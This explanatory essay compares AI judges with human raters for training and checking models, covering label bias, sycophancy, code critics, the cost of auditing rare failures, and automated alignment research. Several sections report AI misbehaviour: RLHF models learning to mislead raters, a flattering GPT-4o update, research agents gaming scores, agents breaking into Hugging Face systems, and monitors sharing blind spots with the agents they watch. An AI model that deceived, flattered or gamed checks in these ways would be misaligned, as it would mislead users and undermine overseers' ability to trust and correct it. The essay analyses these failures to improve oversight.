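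Agreement among the professionals was also modest. OpenAI asked other experts to re-examine work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. In about 23% of their ratings, they judged GPT-5's work to be better. In about 29%, they judged it unfit for use, including roughly 3% in which they called it catastrophic, for instance because it gave a wrong diagnosis. An agreement rate counts a missed catastrophic failure the same as a disagreement over slide layout, so a judge could miss all the catastrophic failures and its agreement rate would fall by only a point or two.

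OpenAI doesn't consider the automated grader a full substitute for experts. It excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader had no internet access, could run only Python and handled non-speech audio poorly. The benchmark also leaves out work that depends heavily on tacit knowledge or on talking to people, which would probably be harder for an AI judge to grade. Rubrics such as HealthBench's make grading easier by splitting one broad verdict into small questions, but somebody still has to choose the questions.

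### Noise shrinks a preference and bias can reverse it

Lambert's rule of thumb distinguishes noisy human labels from biased AI labels, and the mathematics of preference comparisons shows why this difference matters so much for training.

Suppose people who judge carefully prefer answer A with probability $p$, and a careless rater then reverses a fraction $f$ of the verdicts at random. The share of labels that favour A becomes

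$$p' = \tfrac12 + (1-2f)\left(p - \tfrac12\right).$$

If 90% of verdicts favor A over B and the rater reverses 30% of all verdicts at random, 66% will still favor A. A majority will favor A as long as the rater reverses fewer than half of the verdicts, so with enough labels, a reward model will learn to score A above B.

Now suppose people prefer the shorter of two answers 60% of the time. On the reward model's scale, the shorter answer leads by 0.41. If an AI judge gives the longer answer an undeserved bonus of 0.8, the longer answer leads by 0.39 instead, and the judge prefers it 60% of the time. Collecting more labels from this judge only makes the estimate of the wrong preference more precise. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model's answers longer, because longer answers score higher.

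The table shows how often a majority vote is right in an invented example. The raters judge independently and are each right 70% of the time on ordinary pairs, but only 30% of the time on deceptive ones, where most people make the same mistake. The AI judge always gets the same 15% of pairs wrong.

| Verdicts per pair | Raters, ordinary pairs | Raters, deceptive pairs | AI judge, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
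| 1 | 70% | 30% | 85% |
| 3 | 78% | 22% | 85% |
| 7 | 87% | 13% | 85% |
| 11 | 92% | 8% | 85% |

On ordinary pairs, seven raters are needed to outperform the AI judge. At Lambert's prices, their verdicts would cost $7 or more in total, while the AI judge's would cost less than a cent. Adding raters helps only if their mistakes are mostly independent, and on deceptive pairs it makes the result worse.

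### Where to put an advertisement

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, *LLMAdBench*, that can be used to check both halves of the rule. They took 258 conversations, inserted an advertisement at one of four places in the chatbot's answer, and asked people to compare the versions. In half of the comparisons, a label marked the advertisement as sponsored. The annotators answered six questions about each pair, such as which version read more smoothly and which they preferred overall, giving 18,576 human judgments, one per question.

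Eight leading models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered the same questions, choosing A, B or a tie. They matched the human answer between 44% and 50% of the time, which is better than guessing but still poor. Even an ideal judge would disagree with many of the human answers, because each is one person's judgment of two nearly identical texts.

Averages over many pairs are a fairer test, and the averaged human judgments were very consistent. When Ai and colleagues split the conversations into random halves and estimated the preferred placement from each, the two estimates had a reliability of at least 0.95 on every question. People liked an unlabelled advertisement best late in the answer and a labelled one best at the very end. Seven of the eight models preferred the end in both cases, some much more strongly than people did. For labelled advertisements, people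 gave the end position 0.36 and Claude gave it 0.85, on a scale where the scores for the four positions add up to 1.

So far this fits Lambert's rule, since individual people's judgments were noisy and the models shared a bias. A majority vote of the eight models did significantly worse than Qwen3-8B, a small model trained on the human comparisons. Qwen3-8B matched 37% of the human answers on unlabelled advertisements before this training and 56% after it, more than any of the leading models. In this case, a modest set of human labels contained information that the best general models hadn't learned, although Lambert thinks developers rarely need to train their own judge.

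The claim that AI labels have little noise is less well supported. When the researchers swapped the order of the two versions, the models gave inconsistent verdicts in 31% of comparisons on average, and the most stable model did so in 24%. The models also agreed only moderately with each other, with an average kappa of about 0.4. An AI judge may repeat its verdict when given an identical prompt, but this consistency is narrow if changing the order can reverse the verdict.

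Placing advertisements is an unusual task, and the versions differed in little besides the placement, so they are harder to tell apart than most answers. The benchmark shows that AI judges can share a strong preference that people don't have, but not how common this is.

### Order, length and family resemblance

Sensitivity to order is the easiest of these problems to reduce. In 2023, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on only 65% of pairs when Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of the answers. Averaging over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, removes the advantage an answer gets from its position, but when the two verdicts conflict, the developer still doesn't know which answer is better.

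Length is harder to deal with because a longer answer is sometimes better. Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of length alone by adding reworded copies of list items to answers, which made them longer but no more informative. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4, a stronger model, did so only 9% of the time.

AI judges can still favour answers that have been lengthened in less obvious ways. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues told one model to answer either briefly or at length. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was brief and 64.3% when it was wordy. Some of the extra detail was presumably useful, but the model's knowledge hadn't changed. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

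AI judges also tend to prefer their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models could often distinguish their own summaries from those of people and other models. When the researchers trained models to get better at this, the models' preference for their own summaries grew with their ability to recognise them. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar preference for other models trained on text from the judge or a closely related model.

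Patwardhan and colleagues suspect the same problem in GDPval, where their GPT-5 grader was less reliable on strong OpenAI models. Strong models' work is also harder to tell from a professional's, but that can't fully explain the result, because it was on other companies' models that the grader agreed with experts nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other. Choosing a judge from another family could avoid this kind of bias, but a developer that trains a model on verdicts from that model or its predecessor would then have to rely on a competitor.

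### Corrections that AI judges miss

Users sometimes tell a chatbot that its answer is wrong. Earlier research concluded that such feedback was too noisy to be very useful, partly because AI judges didn't prefer the answers that models wrote using it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, asked whether the judges were wrong about those answers.

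The researchers took a strong model's answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, and had Gemini 3 Flash plant a small error in each. For example, an instruction to delete a website's inactive users might become one that deletes every user. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then each tried to improve the damaged answers twice, once with simulated feedback explaining the fix and once without feedback. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,000 pieces of real feedback from public conversations. Finally, they checked whether Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the version written with feedback when only that version had fixed the problem.

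| Problem and improving model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the only fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted error, Qwen3-8B | 49% | 81% | 81% |
| Real complaint, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaint, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback helped in every case, but the judge often chose the answer that was still wrong, or called a tie. It could detect the errors when nothing else differed, choosing correctly at least 96% of the time between an original answer and the damaged copy. After a rewrite, the two answers also differed in tone, structure and formatting. The models made more changes of this kind without feedback, and the judge seems to have favored those changes.

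The results for real complaints are much less certain. The automatic check of whether an answer had fixed the problem agreed well with a human annotator on planted errors (kappa 0.81) but poorly on real complaints (kappa 0.24), so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be errors in the check. The judge also received only the user's original question, not the complaint, which sometimes left it unclear what the user had wanted.

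Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen's answers. Gemini chose the corrected answer 88% of the time on questions where it could also fix the error alone, but 72% of the time where it had needed feedback to do so. A judge is thus weaker on the errors it can't correct by itself, which limits how much a self-rewarding model can improve without outside information.

Paid raters might not have done better. The researchers tried having people compare the rewritten answers and found it very difficult, because the answers were long, the decisive details were small and the topics needed specialist knowledge. The users who complained had an advantage over both raters and AI judges because they knew what they needed and had often tried the answer out. The experiment is a stronger argument for collecting user feedback than for hiring more people to compare answers.

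### What gets votes online

However, user reactions are not a simple measure of quality. For *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), Zhang, Xiang and colleagues collected 1.17 million answers to about 26,000 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. Popular questions attract more votes, so they ranked each answer only against others to the same question and sorted the answers into four levels of engagement.

Researchers asked four AI judges to rank real answers and compared the rankings with the votes. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relation. The correlation was 0.18 for Claude, about 0 for Llama, −0.08 for DeepSeek and −0.13 for ChatGPT. A simple predictor that used scores for the answers' logic, emotional appeal and expression reached 0.36, so the votes weren't just random.

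The researchers also had models write answers aimed at each level of engagement. To make an answer more popular, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations, but on the real sites, votes rose with emotional appeal and memorable phrasing and fell slightly with explicit reasoning. A predictor trained on the models' answers ranked other AI-written answers almost perfectly (correlation 0.95) but showed almost no ability to rank real ones (−0.07).

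The votes are not a reliable measure of which answer is better. A joke can get more votes than a careful explanation, and an answer may do well because it came early or its author has many followers. When Zhang and colleagues asked 100 people which of two answers they would like or endorse, people chose AI-written answers over matched real ones in 60% of comparisons, although they thought the AI's answer looked more human in only 7%. People comparing answers side by side for a study may reward different things from people scrolling past them. A developer has to decide which of these judgments it wants, and it can't settle that by collecting more labels of either kind.

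### Answers that convince raters

Human judgments also have biases that training can exploit. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer from a model before and after RLHF. The tasks were answering questions about long texts and writing computer programs. RLHF made the model no better at these tasks, but it made people more likely to believe that the model was right.

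After training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about texts and 18 points for programs. The trained model was better at picking or inventing evidence for a wrong answer. It also wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried, and its code was harder to read. Nobody had told it to deceive people, but answers that looked right had earned higher rewards, and producing them was evidently easier to learn than answering correctly.

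These mistakes belong in the "deceptive pairs" column of the table above. They are all in the same direction, so a majority vote would accept more wrong answers. More time probably helps, but only if raters know enough to find the error. GDPval's professionals spent over an hour on a comparison, while the annotators in Dzieza's interviews described time limits that kept shrinking.

An AI judge that runs thorough tests on a program would be harder to fool in this way. The same tricks could fool a judge that only reads the program, and a language model trained on its judgments would learn whichever tricks work.

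### Raters who ask a chatbot

Some human labels come partly from AI. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They used keystroke records and a classifier to estimate that workers had used a language model for between 33% and 46% of the summaries.

That test covered one task and only a few dozen workers. Later measurements on another platform, Prolific, gave similar results. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* that about 30% of workers used a language model for a summary. Asking them not to and disabling copy and paste roughly halved the figure. In a survey by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, about a third of participants admitted using a language model for open-ended survey questions.

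All three studies concern writing. Choosing the better of two answers takes less effort than writing one, so annotators have less reason to ask a chatbot, unless the answers are long or the subject is difficult. Expert annotators face both long answers and difficult subjects, and at least one whom Dzieza interviewed used chatbots to write her tasks. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how often experts use chatbots to compare answers.

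This kind of shortcut does more harm than its effect on quality suggests, because it makes the human sample a weaker check on the AI judge. Suppose raters working independently would agree with the judge 70% of the time, but 30% of raters copy the judge model's verdict. The measured agreement rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 79%. The judge then seems more reliable than it is, and a statistical correction based on those labels removes too little of its bias. The developer also pays the human rate for the copied labels.

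### The flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, because people's judgments had misled the company. The rollout began on April 24, and users soon noticed that the new version praised bad ideas, agreed with almost anything and encouraged people's anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI began to restore the previous version on April 28.

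In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, among other changes. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had considered each change beneficial by itself, but later thought that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

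OpenAI's usual checks before release didn't stop the update. Its scores on the company's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process included no specific test for flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

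Millions more ratings wouldn't have helped, because a user can sincerely like an answer that is bad for them. This is a clear exception to the idea that human data has low bias. A few testers, though their objection was vague, noticed something that didn't show up in the large sample. This doesn't show that experts are always better, since OpenAI's account doesn't include how often its testers have raised similar doubts about models that turned out fine.

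The case also shows how much ratings depend on the question people are asked. A thumbs-up records whether a user liked a reply at that moment. If OpenAI had asked the same people a week later whether the advice had been good, it might have received different ratings. An AI judge clearly instructed to penalise flattery might also have caught the problem, but only if someone had thought to include that instruction.

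### A comparison that nobody has published

The existing experiments mostly test one kind of judgment using more judgments of the same kind, which can't reveal the harm from a bias they share. Lee and colleagues relied on human raters to compare their finished models, and the medical experiments with rubrics relied mainly on physicians' criteria.

A better experiment would have one current model write two answers to each prompt, and have experts, ordinary raters and AI judges independently label every pair. The researchers would train a separate copy of the model on each set of labels, using the same method and amount of data. They could train a fourth copy on AI labels corrected with a small sample of expert labels. To compare value for money, they would also repeat the training with as many labels of each kind as a fixed budget buys.

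They would then test the copies on outcomes that none of the judges had seen. For a software repair, they could check whether it still works after three months of use. For a tenant's legal question about a deposit, they could check whether the tenant got the money back. For a forecast, they could wait to see whether it came true. The people assessing the outcomes shouldn't know which copy produced each answer.

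Such outcomes take time to appear and depend partly on luck, so the test would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 63%, the researchers would need about 4,100 cases for each copy. The expert labels would also be expensive. A first review of a GDPval task took 109 minutes and cost about $86 at median wages, so 10,000 comparisons at that rate would cost about $860,000.

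A leading AI company already has the users, experts and models needed for the experiment, and would learn from it whether expert labels are worth their price for its own products.

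## How many people are needed to check AI systems

Expert judgments could be worth paying for even if they came from only a few experts. Once AI judges do the routine rating, people still have several jobs, but only some of these require more work as models produce more text and code.

| Job | What people do | What makes the job grow |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Decide what counts as a good or acceptable answer | New uses, and changes in what people want |
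| Writing hard tasks | Find work that models still get wrong | New professions and better models |
| Auditing AI judges | Read samples of outputs to see what the judges miss | More kinds of failure, and rarer ones |
| Deciding flagged cases | Rule on outputs that an AI judge finds doubtful | The volume of output |
| Investigating incidents | Work out what happened after something went wrong | More incidents and longer records |

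The number of conversations hardly affects the work of setting standards, because a constitution takes as long to write for a thousand conversations as for a billion. But the work never quite ends. According to *Human-AI Complementarity*, people's values keep changing, and AI models are unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them. Developers also need new hard tasks for each generation of models, though not for each answer.

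The number of flagged answers grows with a chatbot's use. Suppose a chatbot gives ten million answers a day and an AI judge flags one in a thousand for human review. If each review takes five minutes, the 10,000 flagged answers take 833 hours, a full working day for 104 people. If the chatbot's use doubles, so does the number of reviewers needed. The developer can set the judge to flag fewer answers, but then more failures will get through.

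Auditors can estimate which of two models people prefer on average from about a thousand human labels, however many answers the models give. They have to read far more answers to find a rare failure.

### The arithmetic of a rare failure

If a failure occurs in a share $p$ of outputs and people read $n$ outputs at random, the chance that they see at least one failure is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance, they need

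$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The table shows how much reading this takes. Five minutes is a reasonable time to review a short answer, but *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's contractors took a median of about fifty minutes to review one code example.

| Failure rate | Outputs to read | At five minutes each | At fifty minutes each |
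|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 hours | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 hours | 25,000 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 25,000 hours | 250,000 hours |

One person could do the 250 hours in about six weeks. The 25,000 hours would take one person about 12 years and cost $2.5 million at $100 an hour. A developer who wanted to finish them in a month would need about 150 people, so the number of people depends on the deadline as well as the amount of reading. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they notice only half, they have to read twice as much.

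The formula doesn't include the total volume of output, but volume affects how rare a failure has to be to be tolerable. Suppose a developer can tolerate ten serious failures a day. At a million answers a day, it has to look for failures that occur once in 100,000 answers. At ten million, it has to look for failures that occur once in a million, and the time needed to read the answers grows from 12 working years to about 125.

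An AI judge can reduce the number of outputs people have to read. Suppose it screens 300,000 outputs and flags 1% of them. People then read 3,000 outputs in 250 hours, a hundredth of the time needed to read them all. If the judge misses half of the failures, it has to screen twice as many outputs to find the same number, and people have to read 6,000, which still takes only 500 hours. But if the judge can't detect that kind of failure at all, people will read thousands of false alarms, find nothing and conclude that the model is safe.

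People can't tell from the flagged outputs how many failures the judge missed. To find out, they would have to read outputs it passed, and for a failure this rare, that would take the original 25,000 hours. A second AI judge may not help much either, because AI judges often share biases.

In an assessment of its models' behaviour in cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. Anthropic learned from the incidents what to look for, and has since added tests for such behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that has no legitimate solution.

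### CriticGPT's bugs and false alarms

AI can also help people review the material it selects for them. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded the bugs they had added. They then compared several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these comparisons to train CriticGPT with RLHF. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had found it.

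In one example, a program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that users could get around the check with a similarly named folder. A file in "/safedir-private", for instance, would pass.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors with a median of five years' Python experience did. On code with natural errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But it also raised more false alarms than people did, flagging trivial issues and bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques identified more real bugs but also included more false ones, so a developer has to choose how many false alarms to accept.

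Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's, but contained fewer false alarms. The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so their main contribution was to remove bad criticism.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on training data that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem and a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, that person found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second person rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. This suggests that using CriticGPT to select answers helped people find about four times as many serious problems per answer reviewed, even though they found nothing that serious in about three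 quarters of the answers it flagged. Because CriticGPT selected the answers as well as critiquing them, the comparison doesn't show how much the critiques alone helped.

The experiment is more than two years old, so current models should find more bugs, but they also have to check much longer programs than the short pieces of code it used. The planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to spot than the natural ones in the test, which people had already caught once. McAleese and colleagues also didn't test whether better reviews produced a better model.

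### When help misleads the reviewer

More recent experiments show that the kind of help AI gives human raters matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, the AI rater left only 280 of 1,918 sentences to people. When people saw its search results and the quotations it had selected, the whole system's accuracy rose by two percentage points to 91.3%. Showing them the AI's reasoning and verdict as well helped when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong, so there was no clear overall gain.

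With more practice, raters also stopped benefiting from seeing the evidence, and they did worse when they saw the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence. By then, individual raters working without help were right 82.7% of the time, slightly more often than a majority vote of five or six less practised raters had been. This suggests that a few experienced people can replace a larger number of beginners, although some raters may have seen the same sentences before.

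*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people who knew less than the model they were checking. In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online discussed difficult questions with a 2023 version of GPT-4, knowing that it was right most of the time. Half first read its arguments for both possible answers. This did not change overall accuracy, but it helped on questions GPT-4 had got wrong. In a second experiment, people researched GPT-4's answers on the internet and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones.

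An earlier experiment had given more hopeful results for people working with a model. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that people had probably contributed mainly by knowing things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. They also cite a review of 106 experiments, in which teams of people and AI did worse on average than whichever was better alone. Adding people with no relevant knowledge can therefore make checking worse as well as more expensive.

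Reviewers may also save less time than a developer expects. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which people oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests. Most started by grading all the tests themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's, which saves no labour. Some of the approaches they preferred took less work, such as concentrating on borderline grades.

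Programmers face a similar problem at work, because colleagues who write code with AI send them more code to review. The results of *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and interviews with reviewers, don't support the idea that using AI for reviews eliminates this problem. These results are only correlations, though, and the interviews suggest that reviewers may turn to AI because they are overloaded.

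AI reviewers seem good at finding individual faults. The AI conference AAAI tried them on its 2026 submissions, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and organisers. Respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. They also said that the AI had trouble telling important problems from minor ones. CriticGPT had a similar weakness two years earlier, when it mixed real bugs with trivial complaints. Deciding which faults matter requires people with good judgment, but they may not have to read every paper.

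### What automated researchers left to people

An Anthropic study from August 2026 tested whether AI agents could do the research needed to correct a model's behaviour, with people mostly setting the goals. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of failure to reduce in small open models:

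- agreeing with a user's false beliefs
- obeying harmful requests in disguise
- following instructions hidden in documents or tool outputs
- seeking power
- deceiving people
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- exploiting flaws in a goal
- hiding uncertainty

Five agents worked on one failure at a time, for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and trained the small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks, whose test questions the agents never saw. It rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities. For all ten failures, the agents found methods that improved the scores and also worked on a hidden benchmark and on larger models.

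For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the ten failures, and they submitted 30 ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. At the study's rates, five agents working that long cost about $130 in model use, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. Neither figure includes the computers used for training or the work of setting up the tests.

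The agents had an advantage in this comparison because they could see their scores and try again, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after submitting them. The agents' figure is also probably too high, because it was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would look about 8 points better than it really was. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, and add that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better.

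Anthropic repeats the caution in its summary, but the most striking figures there also need careful reading. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while six researchers' proposals closed an average of 20%. The best human proposal did much better than the human average, since Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over it at only 20%.

People still decided which failures to study, chose and validated the benchmarks, and set the rules. Chen and colleagues expect people to refine the agents' methods as well. People did not need to supply the starting ideas in these experiments, since the agents did no better in 30 runs that began with a researcher's idea than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

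AI also did most of the checking. One Claude Opus 4.8 monitor read the agents' code before each run, and another looked for cheating afterwards. The second found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%). In most of these, an agent had rerun an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. Chen and colleagues warn that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the monitor was the same model as the agents, so it could have overlooked the same things. People could check for missed cheating by reading a random sample of 300 of the remaining runs. If they found none, they could be 95% confident that cheating occurred in no more than about 1% of all the remaining runs.

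The study is good evidence that a few people can direct a lot of work on failures that already have benchmarks. It is much weaker evidence that they can do the same for new or rare failures, because agents need a score to improve. Somebody has to find examples of a failure before anyone can build a benchmark for it. If the failure occurs once in 100,000 outputs, finding examples requires reading a great many outputs or having a good AI system to screen them.

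### Reading the Hugging Face record

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much there can be to read after such an incident. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, received 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. The entries formed more than 70,000 messages and files. METR also received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long.

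If the transcripts averaged a million tokens each, they would contain about a billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read them all, while METR had three investigators and six days at OpenAI's offices.

The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, which cost about $400,000 in model use and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They read selected passages themselves, checked some of the agents' work and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They also used random samples, for example by trying to trace each of 100 messages to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. From this they concluded that the agents in their dataset wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages.

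The AI analysis contained errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that they had deliberately misled the investigators. METR thinks that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation couldn't have been done in six days without AI.

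Three people were enough to produce a useful account quickly, though nobody knows how many errors remain in it. Their limited list of questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident, including its causes, could take weeks or months.

### Why a few people may be enough

The strongest argument for a small team is that extra reviewers add little once AI has done most of the reading. Practised raters did as well as a vote among beginners, and people who know less than the model may be misled by its answers. The hardest jobs are choosing standards, deciding which faults matter and looking for what the AI judges miss. A few very good people may do these jobs better than a crowd, and a developer can afford to pay them well and can give them as much time as they need.

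Each extra reviewer also finds fewer new failures than the one before. Suppose that 20% of failures look fine to every reviewer, and that each reviewer independently notices 60% of the rest. One reviewer finds 48% of all failures, two find 67%, three find 75% and five find 79%. However many such reviewers the developer hires, they will never find more than 80%. The money would be better spent on a new test, or on a specialist who can recognise the remaining 20%.

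### Why a few people may miss too much

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the best reasons for doubting that a few checkers are enough. The researchers, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, consider AI agents that research how to make more capable models safe. This research includes tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what test results imply about how a model will behave in situations too dangerous to test.

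If developers train agents on human approval, the agents learn to avoid the errors that reviewers notice. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 errors and reviewers would catch 80 of them. Training might remove nearly all of those 80 and leave the other 20. The reports would be much better, but reviewers would find almost nothing wrong with them and might trust them too much. Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", and the model could infer from that name that it is being tested.

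Adding AI checkers helps less when they share mistakes. Imagine ten safety tests, each with a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests are independent, all ten will miss it about once in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that a shared wrong assumption makes them all miss it, the risk is at least 5%, however many similar tests the developer adds.

A small team's limited knowledge makes such assumptions harder to notice. Three excellent programmers probably won't spot a dangerous dose in a nursing plan, and a model used in 50 professions can fail differently in each. This is a reason to employ people with many kinds of knowledge, though they needn't all work full time. It is a much weaker reason to employ many similar raters. Bowkis and colleagues call for better methods of training agents on tasks that people judge badly, rather than for more reviewers. Apart from finding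 errors, a large workforce might still be useful because it has the power to refuse work.

### Planting failures and cutting the team

Developers could measure how many more failures smaller review teams miss by planting known ones. They might hide 300 failures, such as faulty code, dangerous medical advice and attempts to cheat, among 100,000 records of agents' work. Teams of 3, 10, 30 and 100 people would then search separate copies of the records with the same AI tools and the same deadline. The reviewers shouldn't know how many failures there are, and the people who plant them shouldn't be the ones who built the AI judge. With 300 planted failures, the developers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 70% in the share a team finds.

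The larger teams would also have more hours to read, so a second version of the experiment should give every team the same total hours. For example, three people might work 100 hours each, and 100 people three hours each. If the larger team still found more, the likely reason would be that its members knew different things. If the smaller team did as well or better, the developer could give a few people more time. None of the experiments on reviewers described here reduced the team size step by step.

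*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes a test of human approval in AI-run social science, in which three experts assessed all 280 runs. If the human supervisor stopped a project because of a design flaw, the researchers counted this as a success, since no unreliable claim went forward. That is sensible when the flaw is real, but a supervisor who was too quick to see flaws would also let few bad claims through, and would stop a lot of good research. The researchers would have to count false alarms too.

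Planted failures are limited to those somebody thought of, and CriticGPT's planted bugs differed from natural ones. Developers should therefore add records from real incidents that their checks missed at the time, and recruit reviewers who haven't heard about those incidents. The misalignment that Anthropic's audits missed would be a good candidate.

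## Whether a large workforce of raters restrains the company that hires it

A company that needs thousands of people to train its models needs them to agree to the work. If it wanted a model for surveillance or propaganda, some of them might refuse and others might tell a journalist. Replacing them with AI judges would then remove a check on the company as well as saving it money.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) discusses the general form of this problem. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can stop cooperating. Sufficiently capable AI could do their jobs while staying loyal to one person, so a small group could seize or keep power without persuading many others to help.

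Davidson and colleagues write about soldiers, officials and workers in general, so applying their argument to raters is an inference. It fits imperfectly because soldiers have to obey on the day of the coup, whereas raters finish their part before anyone uses the model, and the company doesn't have to ask them again. Raters can therefore restrain a company only during training, and only if they can tell then what the model is for.

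AWU-CWA and TechEquity come closest to claiming that raters have such power. They call data workers essential to AI and a first line of defence when models fail, and they want companies to let these workers organise. Of the workers they surveyed, 54% were concerned about surveillance and 47% about the use of AI to suppress free speech, so many have reasons to object to some projects. But the two organisations are arguing for better jobs and safer products, and the claim that raters can check political power goes beyond that argument.

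Raters could restrain a company by refusing to work, by using their judgments to change the model, or by telling outsiders what they see.

### Refusing the work

A refusal hurts the company only if it can't replace the people who refuse before it needs the data. Suppose 100 of the 500 people on a project walk out. The other 400 can still finish on time if each works a quarter more hours, and many would be glad to. In 科技迷M's version of Dzieza's article, workers plead with supervisors for more hours and mention their children's birthdays or the rent. A vendor can also recruit in the middle of a project, as Victoria's did when it tripled the workforce.

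Few raters can afford to lose the income. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 86% of respondents worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. Contractors also work from home and know each other mainly through the vendor's chat channels. Bianet mentions platforms that monitor these channels for disgruntled contractors. Deniz, who learned by email that he had lost his job at Yandex, thought companies had designed this kind of work to get around traditional unions.

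The main US law on organising protects employees but not independent contractors, so the dispute over raters' employment status also affects whether they can safely strike.

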